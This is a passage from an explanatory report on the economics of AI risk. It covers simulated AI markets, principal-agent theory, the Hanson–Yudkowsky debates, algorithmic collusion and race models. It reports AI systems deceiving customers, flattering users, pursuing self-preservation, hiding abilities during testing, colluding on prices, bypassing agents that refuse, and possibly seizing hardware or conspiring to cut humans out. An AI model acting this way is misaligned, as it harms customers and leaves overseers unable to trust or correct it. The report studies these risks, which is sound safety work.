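Nine of the ten rates rose. El and Zou report in their summary that disinformation rose by 188.6 per cent, but this figure is for Qwen on social media, where the rate went from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. On the same task, Llama became more popular and spread less disinformation. The evidence supports Hendrycks on the direction of the effect, but most of the changes are small. The simulated customers also had no way to punish a lie. When a model invented a silicone watch case, for example, no customer could receive it and send it back.

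Ordinary markets punish some lies through complaints and lost reputation. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, built a simulated marketplace from real product catalogues, in which AI merchants wrote their own listings. Merchants rarely invented features when their product differed from others on sale. When they competed head to head, 63 to 80 per cent of the features they added were false, despite instructions to be honest. The same instructions also called for winning sales or matching rivals, so some of the false claims came from merchants following that part instead. None of the four models tested was a leading one by late 2026.

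Yang and colleagues then gave the marketplace a reputation penalty based on customer complaints. The penalty allowed for the low rate of mistaken complaints that honest sellers receive, so those sellers lost no sales. It protected buyers by cutting dishonest merchants' sales, but alone it barely changed what those merchants wrote. They became much more honest only when a drop in reputation also triggered a prompt to reconsider their recent behaviour. With a lasting reminder, the share of false features fell by about 60 percentage points for the two worst models and by 17 and 34 points for the others. The First Welfare Theorem assumes that sellers respond to lost profit, but these merchants barely did so without a prompt.

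Because the marketplace allows for mistaken complaints, it has a gap like the one in Ely and Szentes's model. A perfectly calculating merchant could fabricate at a rate of about 2 per cent without ever losing reputation, or at 12.5 per cent if mistaken complaints were four times as common. The harm stays limited because successful liars in this marketplace do not multiply.

A deposit can deter deception better than reputation does when buyers eventually discover the truth. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, had AI sellers choose both a product's real quality and the quality they advertised to AI buyers. Sellers exploited the market when ratings were the only check on them. They deceived buyers less when they could back a claim with a deposit that a buyer could win by proving the claim false. Such a deposit requires someone to check the product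 and enforce the payment.

Assistants can also mislead people by agreeing with them too readily, a tendency called sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments on personal disputes, with 1,604 participants. Sycophantic AI made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted it more. Developers who train models on user feedback may therefore reward flattery. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show that a company can gain from sycophancy even if users do not enjoy agreement. In their model, users do not know how reliable an assistant is, and the company wants it to look as reliable as advertised. Complete honesty is never the company's best policy, whatever pattern users follow in checking answers. If they are sufficiently more likely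 to check surprising answers than other answers, the company does best by shifting some answers towards what users already believe.

The market evidence is more encouraging than this theory. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions on subjects such as investments and charitable giving, with or without AI advice. The AI gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, its advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the experts surveyed, 82 per cent had expected the advice to drive people further apart. Users found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Across 102 other models from 17 companies, sycophancy showed no upward trend over time. Customers seem to want only a limited amount of flattery, which supports Cowen's point that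 people spread the AI they like.

Competition may help even when every system is biased, provided that the biases differ. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor who consults AI models from rival drug companies, each of which favours its own company's drug. If there are three drugs and each model overrates its own company's by 3 points, averaging the models' ratings raises every drug's score by 1 point, so the ranking is still correct. They prove that, under certain conditions, competition among such models can serve the doctor about as well as a single unbiased model would. The main condition is that some weighted average of the models' aims is close to the doctor's own.

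That condition fails if all the models share a bias. Models from three drug companies might all overrate drugs compared with surgery, and averaging their advice would not correct it. In Ely and Szentes's economy, all of the machines that spread invest too much in making more machines, so their biases cannot cancel out either.

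## Delegating to agents more capable than their employer

Employers have long used contracts and supervision, as well as prices, to get useful work from people who do not share their aims. Economists call the employer the principal and the worker the agent. A principal-agent problem arises when the two have different interests and the principal cannot see everything the agent knows or does. An agent who can cut corners unnoticed has a reason to do so. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) calls this moral hazard, the standard term.

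Suppose Ana hires Ben to run a project that is worth $200 to her if it succeeds. It succeeds three times in four if Ben works hard and once in four if he coasts, and he wants $30 to make up for working hard. If Ana can see how hard he works, she pays him $30 to work hard and keeps $120 on average. If she can see only whether the project succeeds, she has to offer a bonus for success. Hard work raises Ben's chance of the bonus by 50 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $60 to make up for $30 of effort. He earns it three times in four, or $45 on average. The extra $15 is an agency rent, which is what an agent gains beyond ordinary pay because the employer cannot fully observe or control the agent.

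Rivals for Ben's job can't easily bid this rent away, because Ana knows that someone who offered to work for a $40 bonus would do better by coasting. The rent disappears if Ben can also lose money. If he received $45 for success and paid a $15 penalty for failure, he would still have just enough reason to work hard, and his average pay would be $30. An AI system that owns nothing cannot pay such a penalty, although its owner could threaten to retrain or delete it.

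### What an AI agent might want

It isn't clear that any of this applies to AI, which doesn't get tired or want time off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, so incentive pay cannot influence it. On this view, problems come from incomplete instructions. For example, an agent told to resolve customers' requests quickly may close them without resolving them. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) disagrees, citing evidence that agents built on language models acquire goals such as self-preservation and will deceive people to pursue them.

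Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not cover every situation that might arise, and no employment contract does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared such contracts to the problem of getting AI to do what its designers intend. Between people, as Hadfield and Koh explain, shared norms fill many of the gaps, and both sides keep informal promises because they value the relationship. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers an AI agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling goods online. A human manager would guess most of what the instruction leaves out, such as which methods are off limits, when to ask for consent and whether to pass work to other agents.

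Developers can try to train AI to share their aims, but training can change more than they intended. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which a language model trained to write insecure code also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin. An ordinary bonus scheme does not change an employee's character like that.

### Christiano's forecast and Hanson's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects that people could lose control through this kind of delegation, without a sudden revolt by AI systems. He points out in *What failure looks like* that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to learn how to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade people than to help them find out what is true. Companies and governments that rely on AI would do better and better on their measures while the things they care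 about got worse. Police, for instance, could lower reported crime by suppressing complaints. People would correct the measures until doing so became too complicated for them.

Christiano's other concern is that developers try out many systems and keep those that perform well. A system that wanted influence would also perform well, because that is how it would gain influence. He does not know how often such systems will appear. As in Hendrycks's argument, the ones that seemed most useful and harmless would last longest, unless people understood the systems better than the systems understood the tests. Eventually a general might give an order that nobody carried out. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared this to delegating work to 100 billion employees. People could not then reverse the decision to delegate, because almost everyone doing any work would oppose them.

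Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this is a story about agency failure, which economists have studied at length. Their models usually assume perfectly rational, in effect infinitely smart, agents and typically imply that losses are limited and modest. Hanson expects agents' rents to grow roughly in line with the value of their work, so more capable agents and their employers both gain more. He gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old who needs advisers to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He writes that it is far from obvious that the child does worse on average with smarter advisers, and he suspects the opposite.

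Ana and Ben's project illustrates the point about scale and how it could fail. In the last row of the table, Ben has become better at disguise, so if he coasts, the project looks successful half the time but still succeeds only a quarter of the time.

| Situation | Bonus | Ben's average pay | Agency rent | What Ana keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana can see Ben's effort | None | $30 | $0 | $120 |
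| Ana sees only the result | $60 | $45 | $15 | $105 |
| The same, with all values and costs doubled | $120 | $90 | $30 | $210 |
| Ana sees only the result, and Ben can disguise failure | $120 | $90 | $60 | $60 |

Doubling the stakes doubles both the rent and what Ana keeps, while better disguise quadruples the rent and cuts her gain by almost half. Hanson's reply lists conditions that make agency problems worse, including actions hidden from the principal and other agents, and agents who coordinate easily. AI could worsen both conditions. Copies of one model, for example, may cooperate easily. The list also includes agents who are hard to replace, but here AI should be less trouble than people because an employer can switch to another model.

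Even in the last row, Ana does better than if she paid no bonus, let Ben coast and collected $50 on average. If disguise became even easier, she would stop paying the bonus. An employer who knows the odds never accepts a contract that leaves her worse off than her alternative, so losses in such models stay modest partly because the employer understands what the agent can do.

### What the models leave out

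In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the principal-agent literature to see what it implied about AI. After a long search that included asking several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a company that exploits its customers' mistakes. Hanson said that models with a less rational principal did exist and did not show large rents. When a reader asked for examples, he linked to three papers, but the reader found that none matched his description. Models that make everyone perfectly rational don't help either, because they can't represent an agent that is smarter than the principal.

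Carlier and Davidson also found that a small change in a model's assumptions can completely change the best contract. The field has very few general results, according to a leading textbook. Most models also assume that courts will enforce the contract, an assumption that may not hold for very capable AI.

The most serious gap in principal-agent models is that they usually assume the employer knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett gave Carlier and Davidson an example where this assumption fails. An employer offers a reward for removing carbon dioxide from the air, knowing of only one way to do it. The agent knows of another chemical reaction that would also work but would indirectly kill everyone, and the reward gives it a reason to use that reaction. Garrett thinks economists have given such cases little attention because the conclusion follows so immediately,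 and he warned against reading the literature as ruling them out.

Hanson replied that critics can object to any theory's assumptions, and that real employers are already unaware of a great deal. If this unawareness mattered so much in practice, he said, economists could contribute by modelling it. He added that he had not called the literature strong evidence against Christiano, but had only asked people who think AI is radically different to argue for that view. His request is reasonable, and greater capability is part of the argument. A human employee can surprise an employer only with things a person can do, while a more capable agent has more options that the employer has never thought of. No contract model can show how many of those options would be catastrophic.

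### Child rulers and their protectors

Stuart Armstrong, another safety researcher, took Hanson's example literally and looked at what happened to young monarchs. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, who became Richard III. The Guangxu Emperor of China came to the throne as a small child, and his former regent, the Empress Dowager Cixi, later put him under house arrest. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the chief administrator deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days.

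Armstrong argues that economists find modest losses because they study agents whom strong institutions would punish for gross betrayal. Without that threat, he argues, an agent may take everything. But he picked these child rulers because their advisers had betrayed them. As a reader pointed out, we would need to know whether child rulers lost their thrones more often than adult ones, since many adult emperors and tsars also fell to their advisers. Richard also had rank, money and armed followers, so his success is weak evidence about the effect of intelligence. The cases do show that someone who delegates can lose everything when nobody can punish the agent.

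### When a more capable adviser is worth having

Newer models address the rich child's problem more directly because they don't assume that the principal knows what the agent wants. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a doctor who knows that 40 per cent of patients need a risky treatment but doesn't know which ones. She gains one point for each patient she treats correctly and loses one for each she treats needlessly, so with only this information she treats nobody and scores zero.

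Now she lets an AI study some attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and she gains 0.4 points per patient. A misaligned AI could instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, the share of patients she already knows need treatment, so she cannot detect the lie. She treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 points per patient. If these are the only two possibilities, she should consult the AI only if she is more than 60 per cent sure that it is aligned.

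The doctor can reduce the risk by limiting how many patients the advice affects. If only a quarter of patients need treatment, and the attribute she reveals applies to 1 per cent of them, a misaligned AI can cause needless treatment for at most that 1 per cent, but she also gives up most of the benefit of an aligned AI.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) model an AI that can hide an ability during testing but cannot fake one it lacks. They find that the usefulness of testing depends on whether more capable systems are more or less biased. If they are less biased, an employer in the paper's simplest example can use tests to do as well as if she knew each system's abilities and aims. If they are more biased, testing is useless, and the best she can do is give every system the same fixed permissions. An employer should therefore want more capable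 systems if they also tend to be less biased, but economic theory alone cannot establish that they do.

### How much influence rents could buy

Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his forecast did not require unusually large rents. Ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, and people would lose only relative to them unless a conflict followed. He compared this to China's growth, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms as long as the two countries do not fight. Much of the dispute with Hanson therefore comes from a misunderstanding. A rent measures what an agent gains from the job, not what it does with the money afterwards, so a bodyguard who earns a very small rent could still use it to buy a gun and shoot the employer.

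Small rents can also accumulate. Suppose AI agents keep 1 per cent of world income each year, save all of it and earn 5 per cent a year on their savings. If world income and wealth both grow by 3 per cent a year, and wealth equals five years' income, the agents would own half the world's wealth after about 90 years. If they kept only 0.1 per cent of income, it would take about 200 years. In this invented example, a rent one-tenth the size only roughly doubles the time.

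The calculation depends on AI systems being able to keep what they gain. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, AI Impacts expects that they will often receive no wages and that their earnings will go to their owners. Hanson likewise notes that slave owners took most of what slaves earned above subsistence. An AI system that its owner switches off after each task can't easily save anything.

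Rents can also take forms other than money. Carlier and Davidson suggest thinking of them as compute that an agent uses for its own purposes, and Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models agents that divert compute from their owners. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) studies a more mundane version, in which an AI agent chooses which model to use for a task and how much computing effort to spend, and its client can't see the choice. AI Impacts also imagines an AI that writes good advertisements that slightly further its own goals.

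This is why Carlier and Davidson still think agency models are worth developing for AI. In these models, rents grow with factors such as complex tasks and noisy measures of results, and shrink mainly through competition between similar agents. The models could help estimate how much influence AI agents might gain, but they cannot predict how the agents would use it.

### Corporations as a comparison

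Hanson also believes that people already control agents more capable than themselves. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he describes large organisations as "in effect 'super-intelligences'" compared with individuals, and says competition between them keeps them tolerable.

Companies resemble highly capable AI systems in some ways. A car company can build things that none of its employees could build alone, and it works on thousands of problems at once. It pursues profit, which is a measurable proxy for serving customers, and its shareholders cannot follow most of what it does. AI Impacts points out that the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A single AI somewhat smarter than a person would be far less capable than organisations that people already live with.

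But corporations consist of people, who need the same air and food as everyone else and have families and consciences. Some of them leak documents, refuse orders or resign, and a company whose whole staff walked out could do nothing. Companies also act at human speed, so regulators and rivals usually have months or years to respond. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* expects AI to be more like a team of a hundred von Neumanns thinking a hundred times faster than people do, fast enough to do a year's thinking in less than four days.

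An organisation of AI agents could be as large as a corporation without depending on human consent. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with groups in which copies of the same model took roles such as research director or web-search intern. Ten of the 12 tasks asked for business advice in situations based on conduct that American regulators had penalised. With Anthropic's Opus 4.1, the groups served the client's goals better than single agents did, but scored 2.9 points lower on a seven-point scale for how well they followed Anthropic's published principles.

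Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often. When some agents in a group refused, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Among proposals that attempted the task, a gap of 2.3 points remained. The researchers chose tasks that set profit against ethics, and Opus 4.1 was no longer a leading model by late 2026. Human companies also bypass employees who object, but those employees can still call a regulator or a newspaper.

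Hanson also relies on customers, because a company would quickly see its revenue fall if they left. A reader of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replied that a misaligned superintelligence would not behave badly enough to reduce revenue until it had succeeded. Hanson accepts that some AI ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but he thinks people as a whole would do fine if each venture were a small part of the world. That is plausible if the coups happen separately. In Christiano's worst case, many automated systems fail together, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, and people cannot recover.

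## Rivalry among AI systems and among their developers

How AI ventures treat one another partly determines whether they would fail separately or together. Rivalry among people often protects outsiders. Customers cheated by one shop can go to another, and a small country threatened by one great power can seek help from a second. AI rivals would have to stay close in ability to protect people in this way, because a much weaker system cannot restrain a stronger one. They would also have to keep competing instead of sharing the gains, and their competition would have to leave people better off.

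### The 2008 debate about a runaway leader

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether one AI could get so far ahead that its rivals no longer mattered. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for a very fast rise in an AI's ability as it improves itself.

Hanson asked what makes the best product much better than the rest when many firms are designing the next version of, say, a lawnmower. The gap widens if winning one round helps a firm win the next, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows if firms buy from one another, learn about one another's work through leaks, or share technical standards that make leaked information easier to use. Firms can also survive by serving different niches. Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other, whereas the gaps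 between winners and losers were much smaller when farming and industry spread. He thought the gaps had shrunk mainly because information leaked more easily.

Hanson's example of a leader who did not pull far ahead of rivals was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and an early form of hypertext. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

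Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson's list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own progress. *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares an AI that improves its own thinking to an investor who reinvests the interest. Human technology, it notes, had improved quickly while the brains behind it stayed the same. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to fizzle out or to accelerate sharply, because anything in between would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

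Yudkowsky thought the middle course unlikely, and an invented example shows why. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 further improvements, a single one leads to ten in total and progress stops. If each leads to 1.1, the total passes 1,000 within 50 rounds and keeps growing. Yudkowsky thought that an AI might move suddenly from the first case to the second by getting more hardware, perhaps by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet. An AI might expand onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold.

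A reader objected that compound growth can happen at any rate, so the argument doesn't rule out slow growth. The objection is sound, because the example doesn't establish whether a round takes an hour or a year. Even very fast growth need not produce a single winner. The whole industry can speed up together if developers use common designs and build on one another's work, as Hanson expected them to. He calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would make it about a million times as effective. He thought even that would be far too little for one weak system to take over the world, and he saw no evidence that so many insights remained to be found.

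Yudkowsky replied that technologies differ in how much sharing helps. With some, nobody gets far ahead even if everyone keeps secrets, while others let one competitor dominate unless they all share. He put AI in a third group, in which a single discovery could let its owner take over even if everyone had shared their work until then. Hanson warned that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling, because people who think their rivals want everything have good reason to stop sharing and trading.

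### How close the leaders were in late 2026

So far, Hanson has been closer to right about whether AI projects would share improvements. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of their predictions, credits Yudkowsky with seeing that Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, would not lead to machine intelligence. But he also expected AI projects to use such different designs that improvements would stay where they were made. Most developers have since adopted the same kind of neural network, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech, text and images alike. Yudkowsky also guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. The advances after 2012 needed vast and growing amounts of compute, which makes it harder for a small project to take the lead unnoticed.

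The leading laboratories have similar scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a few months behind proprietary models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long they took to match proprietary models' scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo was 177. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where a weaker system might have to defend itself against a stronger one. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matches proprietary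 models from six to seven months earlier.

But a short lag can become a large gap in ability if progress speeds up. If ability doubles every 93 days, a developer 93 days ahead has a system twice as capable as its rival's. If ability doubled about every nine days, the same lead would make the system about 1,000 times as capable. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of AI research, which is the feedback Yudkowsky had in mind, but that feedback still depended on people. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate its jobs. The present closeness between developers is good evidence of how close they stay while people share ideas and direct the research, but weak evidence of how close they would stay if AI did nearly all of it.

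Published rankings may also miss a leader's best system. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that companies often keep their newest capabilities private for a while. The longer a company does this, the larger the lead it can build before its rivals respond.

Biology offers another reason to expect many AI systems instead of one. In a keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop (2025), Beren Millidge argued that diminishing returns, limited energy and the niches each species creates for others have kept any single species from displacing the rest. He expects AI to diversify for similar reasons. That would prevent one system from taking everything, but it would not by itself protect people, since an ecosystem can stay diverse while any particular species in it dies out.

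### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

Systems that stay close in ability may still stop competing. Two petrol stations, for example, might each earn $10,000 a week if both charge a high price and $4,000 if both charge a low one. A station that undercuts the other earns $16,000 in the week before its rival reacts. It gains $6,000 that week but loses $6,000 in each week of the price war that follows, so a two-week war leaves it worse off than if it had kept its price high. If the rival's software reacts within an hour, undercutting earns the station only about $36 extra before the price war starts.

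Managers who want to fix prices usually have to talk to one another, which is illegal and leaves evidence. In 2020, the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed that simple learning programs can get similar results without communicating. Each program sold its own product and chose among 15 prices, with both sellers' prices from the previous round as its only input. It kept a score of how profitable each price had been in each situation. At first it often tried prices at random, and later it relied on the scores.

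After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the two programs typically earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, which nobody had programmed it to do, and both then returned to high prices over several rounds. Adding sellers helped customers but did not eliminate the extra profit. In the main set-up, the sellers' share of the cartel's extra profit fell from about 85 per cent with two sellers to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

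Few shops could sustain such a long period of trial and error, but language models do not need it. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds, and they also settled on prices above the competitive level, without being told to collude. Agents instructed to avoid anything that undermined profitability charged more than agents reminded that lower prices sell more, and their written plans showed more concern about starting a price war. GPT-4 was obsolete by late 2026, but there is no obvious reason why better models would be worse at this reasoning.

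There is some evidence from real markets too. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. The harm in such cases is modest, and competition authorities can respond. But these cases matter for the wider argument because systems with different owners can cooperate at other people's expense without exchanging a message that anyone could intercept.

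### AI agents competing for jobs

AI agents can also compete fiercely. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated an online marketplace in which AI agents bid for short jobs and the platform chose among them by price and reputation. In each round, an agent could bid for work or give up that income to train in a skill.

When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another and pay kept falling. They also spent less time training. Perhaps they did not learn to keep pay high because, with many bidders and losing bids hidden, they could not easily identify and punish an undercutter. Among the language models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B bid most aggressively. Its winning bids averaged 55 per cent of the client's budget, and it won 93 per cent of the time.

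A few agents could dominate this kind of market because, unlike a human freelancer, an AI agent can do many jobs at once. Chiu and colleagues examined this with 100 simple agents that acted at random. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents get the same amount and close to 1 if one agent gets nearly everything. It was 0.70 when all jobs needed the same skill and 0.24 when there were 64 kinds of skill. Separate niches reduced concentration, as expected from Hanson's list.

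No language model dominated the market. The two most successful of the ten competitors, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5, took about 15 and 14 per cent of it. However, each agent could do at most three of the 16 jobs posted in a round, or 19 per cent, which left little room for domination. A real AI company could avoid this limit by running more copies of its agent.

A price war among AI sellers helps people who hire AI agents but hurts freelancers who compete with those agents. When AI sellers keep prices high, customers pay more, but freelancers can charge more too. Someone who has only labour to sell may therefore need AI systems to compete less with one another.

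### Agreements that people cannot join

Yudkowsky feared that advanced AI systems would cooperate deliberately, and over much more than prices. He told Hanson that it is far easier to argue that AI systems won't leave one another behind than that they won't collectively leave people behind. He thought that if they did not care about people, they could easily agree to cut out humans, who would be slow, defenceless and no longer useful.

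Such agreements might be easier for AI systems to trust than for people. Two generals who promise to disarm must each guess whether the other will do it. Yudkowsky suggested that AI systems might instead examine one another's source code or monitor one another continuously. People could not join on the same terms, because nobody can inspect a human brain to check whether the person will keep a promise.

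This remains speculative. Reading a neural network's code reveals little about how it will behave, and companies have good reason not to let rivals' systems inspect their own. But the pricing experiments suggest that repeated dealings and a credible threat of punishment can be enough without inspection.

Hanson objected that large-scale cooperation depends on institutions such as property rights, which AI systems would need as much as people do. He thought systems that seized human property would endanger the rules that keep the peace among themselves, so it would be far from easy for them to exterminate people while preserving those rules. He also asked why an AI should be entirely selfish just because nobody had specifically designed it to be friendly. On institutions, Yudkowsky replied that human economies also depend on people's sense of honour and group loyalty, which AI might lack.

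Hanson's objection has force if no AI can be sure that it won't be the next victim. But rivals have limited whom they dispossess before. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers that distrusted one another agreed on rules for claiming African territory without inviting African rulers, and property law in Europe survived. AI systems could similarly take people's property while respecting one another's. If they expect that limit to last, Hanson's argument gives them much less reason to hesitate.

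### Why developers might race at a loss

Competition among the companies that build AI creates a different danger. When several companies are closely matched, one is less likely to dominate, but each may be less careful because its rivals are close. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. In their model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed and AGI becomes more dangerous.

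Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In an invented example, AGI is worth $100 billion to the winner if it goes well, but there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm $50 billion. With four equally fast firms, each has an expected gain of $20 billion from the prize and an expected loss of $10 billion from the catastrophe, for a net expected gain of $10 billion.

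| Number of firms | Expected gain from the prize | Expected loss from catastrophe | Result if a firm stays in | Result if it drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion | –$10 billion |
| 8 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $0 | –$10 billion |
| 10 | $8 billion | $10 billion | –$2 billion | –$10 billion |
| 20 | $4 billion | $10 billion | –$6 billion | –$10 billion |

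With more than eight firms, all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. Yet no firm gains by leaving, because the others would carry on and a catastrophe would still harm the firm that left. Dziuda gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), adding that firms may as well take part and hope to win. The example keeps the risk at 20 per cent, but in the paper's model the risk also rises with the number of firms.

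This helps explain why some company leaders ask for regulation while investing billions in the race, since a rule that binds everyone removes the penalty for slowing down. The model also implies that restricting compute could make AGI either safer or more dangerous, because giving each firm more resources increases safety below the critical number and reduces it above that number.

The example assumes that a firm cannot reduce the danger by leaving the race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* considers what happens if a losing developer's misaligned AI can also cause disaster. Each developer then adds to the danger by taking part, and if each adds enough, the only stable outcome is for everyone to pause. Fear of catastrophe can therefore encourage either racing or restraint, depending on how much of the danger each firm thinks it controls.

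### How much a race speeds things up

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the laboratories race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. Delay helps because it gives safety research time to accumulate, and in the model a year of this research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds.

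These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The model is more useful for comparing policies. In it, slowing down one laboratory achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Anthropic made a similar argument in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone would not help if competitors continued.

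Gan's model also gives reason for pessimism about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Audits could still make AI safer, but even if every laboratory had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall only to about 54 per cent.

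The leaks Hanson describes have the second benefit of reducing the incentive to hurry. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead by hurrying. In Gan's model, they then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. This result requires complete and immediate publication, but real laboratories release some findings late and keep others secret. Publication would also help foreign rivals.

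### When self-interest slows the race

Firms might restrain themselves without any rule if they fear for their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms whose capabilities can run ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. Above the threshold, there is a constant or growing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. Two equally advanced firms are better off keeping pace with safety than racing together if

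*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*) × *k*

where *λ* is the yearly risk of disaster from racing, *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and *k* is the yearly growth in profits when both race. If racing makes profits grow by 20 per cent a year and safety advances half as fast as the firms can, racing adds 10 percentage points of growth. It is then worth avoiding only if the yearly risk is at least about 10 per cent.

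Even then, each firm may be tempted to race ahead, since a lead brings extra profit. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the risk is low, and may race or hold back when it is intermediate, depending on what they expect of each other. When the risk is high, racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium. Secrecy about new capabilities makes restraint harder.

This offers some protection, but it starts too late for everyone else because the firms count only their own lost profits. In the example, both firms would prefer to race at a 5 per cent yearly risk of a disaster that might kill millions of people. Some company leaders have urged more caution than the model's firms would. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies soon expressed support.

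### What liability and customers can do

Liability law could make firms count other people's losses too. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson compared AI developers to people who raise pit bulls, who should have to show that they can pay for any injuries. Developers could do this by buying insurance. Insurers would then test AI systems for possible harms, and development would slow where the results were worrying. Hanson acknowledged that Yudkowsky expected insurers, regulators and judges to badly underestimate the danger.

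Ordinary liability cannot cover the worst disasters, because a company worth $100 billion cannot pay for $10 trillion of damage and nobody can collect after human extinction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that well-designed liability can still deter unsafe deployment when extinction is possible, although firms in its model also race at an expected loss under some conditions. Misalignment can cause either a survivable accident or extinction, and a developer cannot know in advance which it will cause. Fear of paying for a survivable accident therefore discourages deployment that could also cause extinction. This works only if courts can make the developer pay and a misaligned system is reasonably likely to cause damage that people survive.

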